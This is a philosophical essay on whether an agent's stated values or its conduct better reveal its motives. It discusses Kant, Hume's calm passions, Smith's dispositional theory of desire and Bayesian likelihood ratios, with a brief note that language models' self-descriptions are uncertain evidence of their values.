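# Whether stated moral views or behaviour reveal an agent's real motives

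## What counts as a motive, an avowal and an effect

A motive is a state of an agent that sets a goal and helps cause action toward it. Nobody can inspect another person's motives directly, so people infer them from what she says about herself and what else she does. The two can conflict, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued over which is better evidence of a person's motives. The same question now arises for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which make statements about what they value and choices that may not fit those statements.

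### One gift, several motives

A woman sends money every month to a famine relief charity. When a friend asks her why, she says that giving is right. Her conduct matches her words, but even together they don't establish her motive.

She may want hungry people to eat, in which case she would be just as glad if somebody else paid. She may give from duty, because she judges that she ought to, regardless of her feelings about the recipients. She may enjoy the standing her generosity earns among colleagues. Or she may have set up the transfer nine years ago and barely thought about it since. Such a habit is a borderline case of a motive, since a routine can produce an action without giving it a goal, but it belongs on the list because it could also explain the same bank statements.

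In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes people so sympathetic that they delight in spreading joy. He compares their motive with the inclination to honour, which can also happen to serve the common good. He then imagines that grief wipes out one benefactor's sympathy, and that the man keeps helping solely because it is his duty. Kant wanted to know which actions have moral worth, but his example also provides a method for telling motives apart: remove one and see whether the action continues. Kant can stipulate that duty is the motive that remains, whereas an observer could rule out only sympathy, because the benefactor might still be helping to protect his reputation.

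In Kant's example, a merchant charges a child the same price as everyone else. Fair prices are also good for trade, so his customers can infer little about his principles from his honesty. Kant also doubts agents' own accounts of their motives. Even when the most searching self-examination finds no motive except duty, he argues, some hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause.

Motives can also operate together. If the donor both pities the hungry and thinks she owes them help, either motive might have been enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *About the Groundwork*, a university teaching page, describes attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to use it in Kant's defence. One proposal was that an act done from inclination has moral worth if duty alone would have sufficed, but it was hard to say what "sufficed" means. This difficulty matters beyond Kant scholarship,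 because people who ask for *the* motive behind a gift assume that it had only one.

### What a motive consists in, and what is evidence for it

A motive has many effects besides the act it aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically she makes herself a cup. If she can't have one yet, she feels the urge to make one, finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea seems like a good idea. Similarly, if the donor is concerned for the hungry, her concern would draw her attention to a headline about a failed harvest, make her uneasy in a month when she missed a payment, and show in what she says. "Effects" here covers attention, feeling and speech as well as outward action.

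Some of these effects, such as the unease, have a phenomenology, meaning that it feels like something to undergo them. Her tendency to notice harvest headlines probably has none, and she may be unaware of it. That tendency is a disposition, a readiness to act, feel or think in certain ways under certain conditions, and she has it even when she is asleep or busy with something else. A motive can have strong effects without a strong phenomenology. David Hume, for example, described "calm passions" that move people while causing little felt disturbance.

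People often confuse the question of what a motive is with the question of what counts as good evidence that someone has it. Wanting to help, for example, might be a disposition to act, a feeling, or something that underlies both, and whichever it is, we still need to know what would be good evidence of it. Doctors easily separate an illness from the evidence for it. They know that a positive blood test is good evidence of an infection but isn't part of what an infection is.

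Knowing what a motive consists in does not settle whether to judge it by what a person says or by what she does. Suppose that a donor's wanting to help consists in a disposition to act. What she says can still be useful evidence, because the disposition covers many situations, most of which will never come up, and each monthly payment shows what she does in only one of them. She may know better than any observer what she would do if she lost her job. Now suppose instead that the motive consists in a feeling that only she has. Her word may still be unreliable, because she can lie about the feeling or misdescribe it.

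An agent may have to work out her own motive from evidence. *Self-Knowledge* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor. A woman called Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds the words "have another" running through her head. She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming. So she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she does want one. Critics reply that a person who has to interpret herself this way is alienated from her own attitudes. Whoever is right about the usual case, Katherine's happiness is evidence of her desire, and she can use it as evidence without taking a view on what the desire consists in.

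### Two senses of "real"

"Her real motive" can mean the effective motive, which produced the action, or the endorsed motive, which she approves of and identifies with whether or not she acts on it. Harry Frankfurt made the second idea central to his account of what a person is.

Suppose the donor would stop giving if her colleagues could no longer find out about it, and would be ashamed to discover this. A cynic says that her real motive is vanity. A friend says that the vanity isn't really her, and that she stands for helping. They can both be right, because the cynic uses "real" for the motive that is effective, which is reputation, and the friend uses it for the motive she endorses, which is duty.

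To identify the donor's effective motive, it is useful to ask Kant's question of what she would do if that motive were absent and everything else stayed the same. To identify her endorsed motive, it helps to see how she reacts to learning that she has fallen short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Akeel Bilgrami's description of a commitment as a state for which we should be ready to criticise ourselves if we fail to live up to it, and to try to do better. Bilgrami has beliefs in mind, but the description fits endorsed motives well. If the donor felt ashamed and quietly made a second transfer, that would be good evidence that she endorses giving from duty, but it wouldn't show whether the cynic is right about the first transfer.

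Her answer to her friend, "I give because it is right", combines the two senses. It expresses the moral view that giving is right, and the word "because" adds the causal claim that this view produces the payments. She could sincerely hold the view and still be mistaken about why she pays.

### Avowals are behaviour too

An avowal is an agent's first-person statement of what it values, wants or acts for. Avowals are themselves behaviour, though discussions of motive often contrast the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence anyone has for another person's states of mind is that person's behaviour, "prominently including their verbal behavior". It is more useful to contrast what agents say with what else they do, though some acts, such as signing a public pledge to donate, fit both categories.

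An avowal's value as evidence depends partly on how it comes about. If it is a report, it is as reliable as the speaker's self-knowledge and candour. Expressivists such as Dorit Bar-On think instead that "I'm in pain" comes directly from the pain, as a wince does, without any judgment or weighing of evidence. That seems plausible for pain and for "I want some water", but it fits the donor poorly, who is explaining a practice of several years to a friend who asked. On Victoria McGeer's account, saying "I want to go to the beach" commits the speaker to acting as someone who wants that would act. She thinks people are good at predicting their own conduct partly because they can make the predictions come true. If so, the donor's avowal may be better evidence about next year's payments than about last year's.

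Parrott notes in *Expressing First-Person Authority* that when someone tells us about her beliefs, desires or intentions, we ordinarily presume that she is right. The standard explanation is that she is well placed to know. Parrott rejects this and argues that we defer to her because of her agency. If he is right, the fact that we usually take people at their word is weak evidence that what they say is accurate.

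Language models also produce sentences of the same form, but they learn to do so in an unusual way. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of mostly human writing, which includes many people explaining what they care about. They then train it further, with example conversations and ratings of its answers, to behave as a helpful assistant. When the model writes "I care about honesty", the sentence may come from writing it learned to continue or from answers its developers rewarded. It may also reflect some state that guides the model's other choices, but we cannot tell from the sentence alone whether such a state exists.

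### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio gives a way to compare an avowal with other conduct on a single scale. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows how to use it. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and learning the evidence multiplies them:

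odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence shifts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the competing hypotheses must exclude each other, and we can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence only if those pieces are independent once we assume a given hypothesis.

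Suppose the donor also collects for the charity in the street. Her friends think one motive mainly governs how she handles the money, but they can't decide whether she cares about honesty or about approval. Most people care about both, but only one can be the main motive, so the two hypotheses are mutually exclusive. Her friends start by giving each a 50% probability. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

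| What she does | Probability if she cares about honesty | Probability if she cares about approval | Likelihood ratio | Probability of honesty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that she cares about honesty | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Counts her tin in front of the other volunteers and declares the full sum | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Counts her tin alone, believes that nobody could know the total, and hands over every note | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |

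If the avowal and the unobserved act are independent given her motive, their combined ratio is 1.03 × 4, or about 4.1. Odds of 4.1 to 1 mean the probability of honesty is a little over 80%. The act alone would have raised it to 80%, so the avowal adds about half a percentage point.

The avowal is weak evidence because a person who wants approval has nearly as much reason to profess honesty as an honest person has. For the same reason, the public count is hardly any better, even though it is a deed. Because nearly everyone says they care about honesty, her friends would learn more if she refused to say so. On these numbers, the ratio for a refusal is 0.02 to 0.05, or 0.4, which would lower the probability of honesty to 29%.

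The starting odds also matter. If her friends had started by giving honesty only a one in ten chance, the same avowal and unobserved act would together have raised that to about 31%.

The figure of 4 also depends on her having believed that nobody could check. If she suspected that the charity weighs its tins, the ratio would move back toward that of the public count, because an approval-seeker would then have good reason to hand over every note. It doesn't matter whether her belief was correct, since an approval-seeker who wrongly thinks nobody can check will still act as if nobody could.

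Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If McGeer is right that avowals commit people, the donor may become more likely to hand over the money because she told her friends that she cares about honesty, even when she is alone and even if she originally wanted approval. If the avowal raises an approval-seeker's chance of returning every note from 0.20 to 0.30, and leaves an honest person's at 0.80, the ratio for the act drops from 4 to about 2.7. The probability of honesty given both pieces of evidence is now 73%.

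## Hume on calm passions known by their effects

The donor's friends infer a motive they can't see from what she does with her tin. Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity*, a chapter of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that we always reason about other people this way. We learn from experience which motives usually go with which actions, just as we learn what happens when one moving body strikes another, and we then infer either from the other. Two chapters later he adds that some motives disturb the mind so little that we know them mainly by their effects. He needed this claim to defend his view that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was entitled to the claim.

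### Actions as signs

One of Hume's examples is a prisoner with no money or influence, who sees that the gaoler's stubbornness will keep him in as surely as the walls will. He works on the stone because he has more hope of shifting it than of changing the gaoler's mind. Later, on the scaffold, he foresees his death as certainly from his guards' loyalty as from the axe.

Hume reasons about what people say in the same way. We believe the historians who report Caesar's death, he says, because so many writers would not have conspired to deceive us when they had nothing to gain and risked their contemporaries' ridicule. So we decide how far to trust a statement by considering why the speaker would make it. The donor's friends did this when they discounted her claim to care about honesty.

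Onlookers sometimes understand an action better than the agent does. While we are acting, we feel "a certain looseness", as though we could just as easily do something else, and if anyone denies that we could, we may do something capricious to prove it. Hume replies that our motive is then the wish to show that we are free, and that a spectator can usually infer what we will do from our motives and character. But he admits that when people's motives conflict, it is very difficult to judge what they will do.

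Moral judgments depend on the same inference. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a later chapter of the *Treatise*, Hume says that an outward action has no merit of its own. We praise the motive behind it, and attend to the action only because we can't see the motive directly. If we blame a woman for failing to help someone, and then learn that she badly wanted to help but something we didn't know about prevented her, he says we withdraw the blame and think as well of her as if she had helped. Repentance also clears a wrongdoer, especially if he visibly reforms, because his past actions are then no longer proof of what he is like.

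These signs can mislead people, including the agent. Hume describes a man who feels no gratitude but still does what a grateful man would do. He may hope to become grateful through practice, or he may want to hide from himself that he isn't. Anyone who judged his motive only by his deeds would get it wrong.

In this passage Hume also accepts that a sense of duty can produce an action without any other motive. He adds that people must commonly have some other motive for such actions, such as gratitude, because otherwise the actions would have no merit, and the sense of duty depends on that merit. So he could agree with the donor when she says she gives because it is right, and would object only if she added that reason had moved her.

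### Why reason sets no ends

Hume argued against a tradition in which virtue consists in reason overcoming passion. Wright (2009), in *Motivation*, traces the tradition back to Plato, who wrote of a civil war in the soul, and identifies a more immediate target in Samuel Clarke, a follower of Newton who located virtue in the rule of reason over irregular desires. Philosophers now call anyone who thinks that reason can set ends by itself a "rationalist". Hume set out to prove that reason alone never produces an action and can never oppose a passion.

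Hume first divides reasoning into two kinds. One is demonstration, which concerns relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what he can do with the total when he pays his debts or goes to market. He gets the total by arithmetic, but he has a use for it only because he already wanted something.

The other kind of reasoning concerns causes and effects in the world. When an object promises pleasure or pain, we feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think would bring the object about or prevent it. Reasoning identifies these causes and so directs our impulse to act, but it does not supply the impulse. Hume says that if we were indifferent both to a cause and to its effect, learning that they were connected could not concern us in the least.

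Hume's second conclusion is that reason can't hold back a passion. Only a contrary impulse can do that, and anything that gives such an impulse could have produced an action if it had operated alone. Reason can't produce an action, so it can't give a contrary impulse. This is what he means when he calls reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that passions cannot conflict with reason, because reason can conflict only with what can be false. My anger, he says, is not a copy of anything, any more than my height is, so it cannot be false. We call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a mistaken belief that something exists or that some means will work, but the fault lies in the belief. If I long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, the longing stops once you convince me that it isn't. Without such a mistake, I could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on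 my finger and make no error of reasoning.

### The student who stays in

These arguments face an obvious difficulty, because people often seem to act from reason and against what they want. In *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, Qu gives the case of a student who reluctantly revises for a test instead of going to a party. She feels a passion for the party and none for revising, and it seems to her that reason makes her revise anyway. If she is right, reason has both set an end and defeated a passion.

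Hume's answer is that the student does have a desire that favours revising, but a calm one. He says some desires are real passions and yet cause "little emotion in the mind", and that we learn of them more from what they lead us to do than from how they feel. Reasoning usually causes little emotion too. People who don't examine their own minds closely assume that two states which feel alike are the same, so they mistake the calm desire for a conclusion of reason.

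Hume recognises two kinds of calm desire. Some are instincts, among which he lists benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children. The other kind is a general appetite for good, and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such". Garrett, in *Hume’s Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, explains that "good" here covers both pleasure and the things that give it. He adds that commentators often call this general appetite an instinct too, although Hume lists it separately. The student's calm desire could well be of this general kind, since she wants her life to go well and can see that passing the test would help. If the donor wants hungry people to eat, her desire is closer to benevolence.

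The same desires can also be violent. Hume says that when someone injures him, he often feels a violent resentment and wants that person to suffer, regardless of any advantage to himself. The distinction between calm and violent passions is therefore not the same as the distinction between good and bad motives.

Hume uses a story from Greek history to show how gentle the general appetite can be. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan which would benefit them greatly but which he had to keep secret. They had him describe it to Aristides, whom they trusted, and Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust. The Athenians rejected it unanimously. The historian Rollin admired a whole people for putting justice above interest. Hume found the vote much less remarkable. The Athenians didn't know that the plan was to burn the fleet of the other Greek states,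 so they had only the bare idea of "an advantage" to tempt them, and that was a mild temptation. People with only a modest attachment to justice would probably have voted the same way, so the vote was weaker evidence of the Athenians' motives than Rollin supposed.

### Why calm is not weak

Hume holds that how strongly a passion moves us can differ from how strongly we feel it. Once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", he says, it usually stops producing noticeable agitation, because habit and its own force have overcome everything that resisted it. He concludes that we must distinguish a calm passion from a weak one, and a violent passion from a strong one.

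The donor set up her transfer nine years ago and now barely thinks about it. Her concern for the hungry may have faded, or it may have become so settled that nothing in her opposes it. Her friends can't tell which has happened from how she feels on the day of the payment. They would learn more if the bank cancelled the transfer by mistake and they saw whether she set it up again.

Even that test would leave some doubt, because custom, according to Hume, not only calms a passion but also makes a repeated action easier and inclines us to keep doing it. It strengthens our tendency to act while weakening our response to what happens to us. So a donor could give more reliably every year while pictures of famine moved her less, and part of her giving might now come from the inclination she acquired by repetition.

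Distance also calms passions, so the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far away. The party is tonight, whereas most of what the student would gain from the test is months off. Hume returned to this in his *Dissertation on the Passions*, observing that we say we avoid a distant evil "from reason", but the same evil close at hand produces horror and fear. Conflict, unlike custom, makes passions more violent, because the struggle between opposing passions causes fresh agitation, which feeds whichever one dominates. Hume thinks this is why people want what somebody has forbidden. The student's longing for the party may feel so intense partly because she is resisting it.

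Hume defines "strength of mind" as the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. Which kind prevails depends on a person's general character and present mood, and nobody is so strong-minded that she never gives in to a violent passion. When someone resists temptation, on Hume's account one of her desires has overcome another, whereas a rationalist would say that she has governed her desires by reason.

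Hume still says that violent passions generally influence the will more than calm ones, although calm passions can often control them with the help of reflection and resolution. He advises anyone who wants to push a man into doing something to work on his violent passions. How intensely a person feels is therefore some guide to what they will do, at least in the heat of the moment.

### The charge that the reply is ad hoc

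The student reports no desire to revise, and Hume answers that she has one but hasn't noticed it. A defender of almost any theory could reply in the same way. Someone who believed that all action comes from envy could explain every apparent exception as envy too calm to notice.

Qu cites two philosophers who find the reply unsatisfactory. Barry Stroud wrote in 1977 that Hume doesn't "prove, or even make very plausible" the claim that a passion must always be present when we act. Rachel Cohon wrote in 2008 that the appeal to calm passions seems inadequate if we read it as an empirical claim. They worry that the reply is ad hoc, meaning that our only reason to believe in the student's calm desire is that the theory would fail without it.

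Hume has a partial answer, because he says what makes a passion calm, and we can check whether a motive is an old habit or has a distant object without first accepting his theory. The student is acting for the sake of something distant, so if she has a desire to revise, we should expect it to be calm, though this doesn't show that she has such a desire.

### Making the claim true by definition

Stroud responded by redefining desire. To want something, he suggested, might just be to be disposed to act when you come to believe that an action will lead to it. On this view a desire needn't be a separate item in the mind that produces the action. The student's revising, together with her belief that it would help her pass, is then enough to show that she wanted to pass, without anyone having to find a feeling. John Bricke reached a similar position by adopting Michael Smith's idea that beliefs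 are meant to fit the world, while desires are meant to make the world fit them. Whatever sets an end must then be a desire.

Qu argues that this reply faces a dilemma. Suppose first that a desire is just whatever sets ends. Then "desires set ends" is as trivial as "egg-breakers break eggs", if an egg-breaker is defined as anything that breaks eggs. It doesn't refute the rationalist, who can accept the definition and add that reason is a desire in this sense. Hume himself mocked ancient philosophers who responded to every puzzling phenomenon by naming a hidden "faculty" responsible for it.

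If the definition of a desire includes something more substantial, such as a certain kind of feeling, then the claim that only desires set ends would be a real discovery. But it would also be a claim about what causes what, and Hume held that such claims can't be true by definition. He wrote elsewhere in the *Treatise* that, before we have experience, "any thing may produce any thing".

Qu does not object to describing a thing by what it does, as long as the description also says enough about the thing for us to check. Physicists describe the Higgs boson as the particle that gives other elementary particles their mass, but also as a vibration in a certain field, so if tiny fairies turned out to weigh particles down, nobody would conclude that Higgs bosons were fairies. In the student's case, however, both sides agree that the state keeps her at her desk. According to Qu, the only thing left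 to check is how the state feels, and to the student it feels more like a belief than a desire.

The dilemma works against anyone who tries to defeat the rationalist with a definition, but it doesn't show that desires aren't dispositions. A definition can be uninformative and still correct, and a disposition needn't be as bare as the egg-breaker's. A desire to pass might also show in what the student notices next week, or in how she reacts to the news that she has failed.

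### Whether people feel their calm passions

The ad hoc charge would be much more serious if nobody could feel a calm passion. As Qu reports, Stroud thinks that we can detect one only through its supposed effects, and Smith reads Hume as saying that calm passions have no phenomenology. Daniel Shaw (1989) takes them to be dispositions to have certain desires if we thought about the relevant objects. All three readings raise a problem for Hume's own system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions*, he classes passions as impressions, which are lively perceptions with a certain feel, and it is hard to see what an unfelt impression could be.

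Qu replies that Hume wrote "little emotion", which is not the same as none. We feel contentment, for example, even though it causes no disorder in the mind. Hume also says that people confuse calm passions with reason because the two have similar sensations, so both must have some sensation. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he says that we never need to suppose that passions existed and operated unperceived.

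Garrett thinks that we feel calm passions, although he quotes a passage near the start of Hume's discussion of the passions which allows that a passion may become so soft as to be "in a manner, imperceptible". He points out that Hume uses "emotion" to mean any mental feeling, felt agitation, or occasionally a purely physical movement. On this reading, when Hume says that a calm passion produces little emotion, he means that the feeling brings little agitation with it. So we are less conscious of the passion at the time and remember it less well, though we can often infer it easily from what we did.

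Paxman (2015), in *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul*, also rejects the idea that calm passions lack feeling. On her reading, a passion is violent if it disrupts our natural or customary ways of thinking, and calm if it doesn't. A parent can feel steady affection for a child while planning the day, but panic about the child would disrupt the planning. This reading fits Hume's words about "disorder" well, and it means a calm passion need not be faint.

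Hume also held that we can't be mistaken about our own impressions, so it remains puzzling how the student could be wrong about her own state. Qu answers that she misclassifies what she feels, as a drinker might taste the cherry in a wine and call it strawberry. James Baillie suggests that a refined observer could pick out calm passions, much as two men in a story Hume retells from *Don Quixote* taste iron and leather in a barrel of wine when nobody else can. In the story, someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong, which proves the tasters right, but the student has no similar way to check her judgment.

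*Self-Knowledge and Hume's Phenomenology of the Passions* (2021) argues that Hume's theory supports a sceptical kind of self-knowledge, in which we learn to describe how a passion feels without always identifying which passion it is. We can ask whether it is pleasant or painful, calm or violent, invigorating or softening, and whether it pushes us toward a particular action. The student could truthfully report a calm and slightly unpleasant push toward her desk. That would be safer than saying "reason made me do it", because it doesn't include a theory about where the push came from.

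Introspection gives Hume some support, but not much. Qu thinks some students in this position would report a faint desire to stay in and study, while others would describe what they notice as a belief or something similar. Qu grants for the sake of argument that a good many would side with the rationalist.

### Qu's defence

Given this concession, Qu defends calm passions by comparing whole theories of motivation. Let *M* stand for "sets an end", *P* for "is a passion" and *R* for "is reason". The two theories are:

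Hume: ∀x (Mx → Px)

Rationalist: ∀x (Mx → (Px ∨ Rx))

Hume holds that only passions set ends, while the rationalist holds that reason can set them too. Qu judges the two theories by how well they fit what we observe, how much they explain and how simple they are. Hume's theory is simpler because it needs only passions, which the rationalist also accepts. Qu thinks it also explains more, because the rationalist relies on a rather mysterious faculty of practical reason. The rationalist's theory fits what we observe better, because of cases like the student's. Qu concludes that Hume could reasonably prefer his own theory overall and then reinterpret the student's case in light of it.

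Qu's other argument uses one of Hume's rules for judging causes, that the same effect always comes from the same cause. Qu takes the rule to concern the deepest causes. Matches and lightning can both start fires, for example, but the deepest causes of both fires are heat and something that burns. The rationalist breaks the rule by claiming that two unrelated causes, reason and passion, can each lead people to set ends. A rationalist could respond that acting from reason and acting from passion are different effects, but Qu sees no principled basis for separating them, because the behaviour doesn't seem to differ in any relevant way.

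As Qu states the two theories, Hume's entails the rationalist's. If everything that sets an end is a passion, then everything that sets an end is either a passion or reason, so the rationalist's theory can't be less probable than Hume's. To make them rivals, we need only add to the rationalist's theory the claim that reason sometimes does set an end. By appealing to simplicity, Qu then in effect gives Hume's theory better starting odds, to make up for evidence from introspection that favours the rationalist. It is unclear how much better those odds should be, and Qu accepts that there are no firm rules for weighing simplicity against fit with the evidence. Hume himself blamed the love of simplicity for the theory that all motives are selfish.

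The argument from causes has a different weakness. Hunger, resentment and kindness to children are very different states, and it isn't obvious why they should count as one cause while reason counts as another. If they belong together only because they all set ends, the same problem arises as with the egg-breakers. Garrett thinks Hume tells kinds of passion apart by how they feel. But if feeling is also what makes something a passion, the student's case is a difficulty again, since what moves her doesn't feel like a passion.

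Qu's defence answers the charge that Hume invented calm passions merely to save his theory. Scientists are often right to keep a good general theory when a few observations seem to go against it. But the defence gives us much less reason to think that this student had a calm desire.

### What the student's evidence is worth

The student's motive for revising was strong enough to keep her from the party, even though she felt little pull toward her desk. If a motive is settled, or aims at something distant, we should expect it to feel faint even when it is strong, so we can infer almost nothing about its strength from how faint it feels.

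She says that she didn't want to revise and did so because she knew she should. She would probably say this if the rationalist were right, because it would be true. She would also be likely to say it if Hume were right, and could say it sincerely, because she would have mistaken a calm desire for reason. If, to use invented numbers, nine in ten students would say it in the first case and seven in ten in the second, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3 in the rationalist's favour. That would raise a 50% probability that the rationalist is right to 56%.

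Her conduct doesn't settle the matter either, since both theories predict that she will revise for the test. If we watch her for longer, her calm concern may turn into dread as the test approaches. Hume would say that the same passion has become violent because its object is now near, but a rationalist can say that her judgment hasn't changed and that she now also feels fear.

Her conduct can still show what she was aiming at. If the lecturer cancels the test and she goes straight to the party, her friends will have good reason to think she cared about the result and not the subject. But they won't know whether a desire or a judgment had kept her in.

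## Whether a desire is a feeling or a disposition

The student says that she felt no wish to revise. If a desire is a feeling, her report is strong evidence that she had no desire to revise. If a desire is a disposition to act, her revising is evidence that she had one, whatever she felt. Michael Smith made an influential case for the dispositional view. Philosophers who reject it have explained desire in terms of pleasure, attention or learning, and each proposal changes what counts as good evidence of what the student wanted.

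### Smith's case against felt desires

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues against the view that a desire is a feeling, like an itch, and that to have a desire is just to feel it.

One of his objections is that people have desires they don't feel. The donor still wants hungry people to eat while she fills in her tax return, feeling nothing about them. Some desires, such as hunger, may always come with a feeling, but even that is uncertain. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, points out that hungry people can be distracted. It isn't clear whether the feeling then goes away or they stop noticing it, as can happen with wounds on a battlefield.

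Smith also objects that people can be mistaken about what they desire, whereas it is hard to see how they could be mistaken about having an itch. Suppose a man says he goes to an evening class because he wants to learn Italian. When the woman who sits next to him drops out, he stops going within a fortnight and has no interest in finding another class. He wasn't lying, but he was probably wrong about what he wanted. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people may also misidentify their feelings. Anyone who accepts Qu's comparison with the drinker who mistakes cherry for strawberry could say that the man felt his desire for company every week but took it for an interest in Italian.

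Finally, a theory that treats desires as feelings must explain how they have content. The donor wants hungry people to eat, and her desire is satisfied if they do. An itch isn't about anything, so if her desire were a feeling of that kind, nothing would make it a desire for this outcome rather than another. But Smithies notes in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that pleasure is always directed at something, because a person who is pleased is pleased that something is so. A theory that explains desire by pleasure can therefore explain how desires have content.

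### Smith's dispositional alternative

Smith's own view is that to desire something is to have a set of dispositions. *How moral knowledge motivates* (Proctor, 2010) quotes his later restatement, in which each disposition is a readiness to do a particular thing in particular conditions. The conditions include the agent's other desires and her beliefs about which actions would get her what she wants. So if the donor wants hungry people to eat, she is disposed to send money to a charity she believes will feed them, and to switch to another if she learns that the first spends the money on offices.

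On this view a desire can also include a disposition to have certain feelings, so Smith can accept that hunger feels like something and that many other desires usually don't. He can also explain the Italian student's mistake, since people are often wrong about what they would do if things changed.

The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that Smith's three objections also apply to Smith's own view. He says that if a desire produces feelings, it presumably causes them, although Smith had tried to stay neutral on whether motives are causes. Proctor grants this but thinks it weakens Smith's position only a little.

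Miller also says he knows immediately that he wants to finish his book by the weekend. He doesn't infer it from a theory about how he would behave in other circumstances, as he would apparently have to if the desire were a set of dispositions. Proctor replies that people can often find out what they are disposed to do by imagining the situation.

Proctor takes Miller's objection about content more seriously. There are endlessly many sensible ways to quench a thirst, depending on the situation, but a person who lives for a finite time has only finitely many dispositions. So no list of her dispositions seems to amount to exactly the desire to quench her thirst. She may also fail to do what would satisfy her desire, and then her dispositions would point to the wrong end. Proctor concludes that we should reject the dispositional view. That seems too quick, because the objection comes from a general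 puzzle about how dispositions could fix what anyone means by a word. It also applies to dispositional accounts of belief, and it gives us no reason to return to the view that desires are feelings.

### Direction of fit

Smith distinguishes desires from beliefs by their opposite "directions of fit", not by how they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief to a declarative sentence, which is true if it matches the world, and a desire to an imperative, which is fulfilled when the world changes to match it.

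Smith explains the metaphor in terms of what beliefs and desires do. When someone perceives that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, but a desire that *p* tends to remain and to dispose her to bring *p* about. When Nora sees that her cup is empty, she stops believing that she has tea, but she still wants some and puts the kettle on.

Smith then uses direction of fit to argue that every action done for a reason involves a desire. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that disposes one to make the world fit the goal, and such a state is a desire. If this is right, the student had a desire to revise or to pass, and she could have worked that out without looking for a feeling.

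Critics reply that no single notion of fit supports both steps of Smith's argument, which has to separate beliefs from desires and show that whatever moves people to act belongs with desires. If fit is defined by what states cause, we can't assume the second step, because some beliefs, including moral ones, at least seem to move people. Proctor reports the philosopher G. F. Schueler's argument that anyone listing what each kind of state does would first have to decide whether beliefs really do move people, so the list couldn't be an independent reason for thinking that they don't.

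*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) recommends explaining fit by what ought to happen instead. A belief ought to match the world, and if it doesn't, the believer has made a mistake. Nora makes no mistake by wanting tea when she has none. This separates beliefs from desires well, but it leaves open which of them cause actions. A state that ought to match the world could still get somebody out of her chair. Proctor finds this reading much more plausible than the causal one but denies that it can establish Smith's conclusion.

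Smith also argues that no single state could have both directions of fit, since it would have to both disappear and remain in response to the same perception. Holton thinks this confuses two contents. If someone's belief that racism is wrong moved her to act, it would move her to reduce racism, not to change whether racism is wrong. She can therefore keep both the belief and the aim without contradiction. According to Holton, Smith can then appeal only to simplicity, arguing that we gain nothing by adding such states to our explanations.

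*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in the same journal and year as Smith's paper, also concludes that his arguments don't settle the dispute in Hume's favour. *Pleasure and Desire* goes further and denies that desires have this direction of fit at all. On that account, desires correctly or incorrectly represent how valuable each option is, and only the intentions we form as a result aim to change the world.

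Direction of fit is useful for describing what the student's friends want to know, but it doesn't show that a desire kept her at her desk. Smith's objections to felt desires can be sound even if this further argument fails.

### Testing the action-based definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory the most widely held account of desire. In its simplest form it says:

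An agent desires *p* if and only if she is disposed to act so as to bring about *p*.

A woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that brings about stuttering, so according to this definition she wants to stutter, which is obviously wrong. A better version includes her beliefs:

An agent desires *p* if and only if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring about *p*.

This excludes the woman's stutter, because she isn't choosing actions on the ground that they will make her stutter. But Dennis Stampe found a case that is also a problem for the better version. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought unnerves him so much that he becomes disposed to serve that way. He is then disposed to do something he believes will produce a double fault, even though he doesn't want one.

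Some philosophers respond that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the relevant action. A belief that one is about to double-fault doesn't have the function of causing double faults, even if it sometimes causes them, so this account correctly implies that the tennis player doesn't desire to double-fault. A spectator therefore can't identify a desire just by finding a reliable link between what someone believes and what he does, since the player's belief is linked to his double faults in this way without his wanting them.

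Warren Quinn imagines a man who switches on every radio he can find, without any pleasure or satisfaction. Holton asks whether we would say that this man wants the radios on. He compares the man with a person Elizabeth Anscombe describes, who says "I want a pin", receives one, announces that his wish is gratified, and puts the pin down. Many people hesitate to say that either of them really wants anything, and Holton suggests that desire may require some pleasure in the prospect of getting what one wants.

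A defender of the action-based theory could say that the radio man has a real but strange desire. The large psychological literature Holton also mentions, in which wanting and liking can occur separately, gives this some support. If an addict can want a drug without liking it, then the absence of pleasure doesn't prove the absence of desire. Still, if we watched the radio man for an hour, we might not be able to tell him from someone who loves music, so if the two want different things, the difference is in what they feel and notice.

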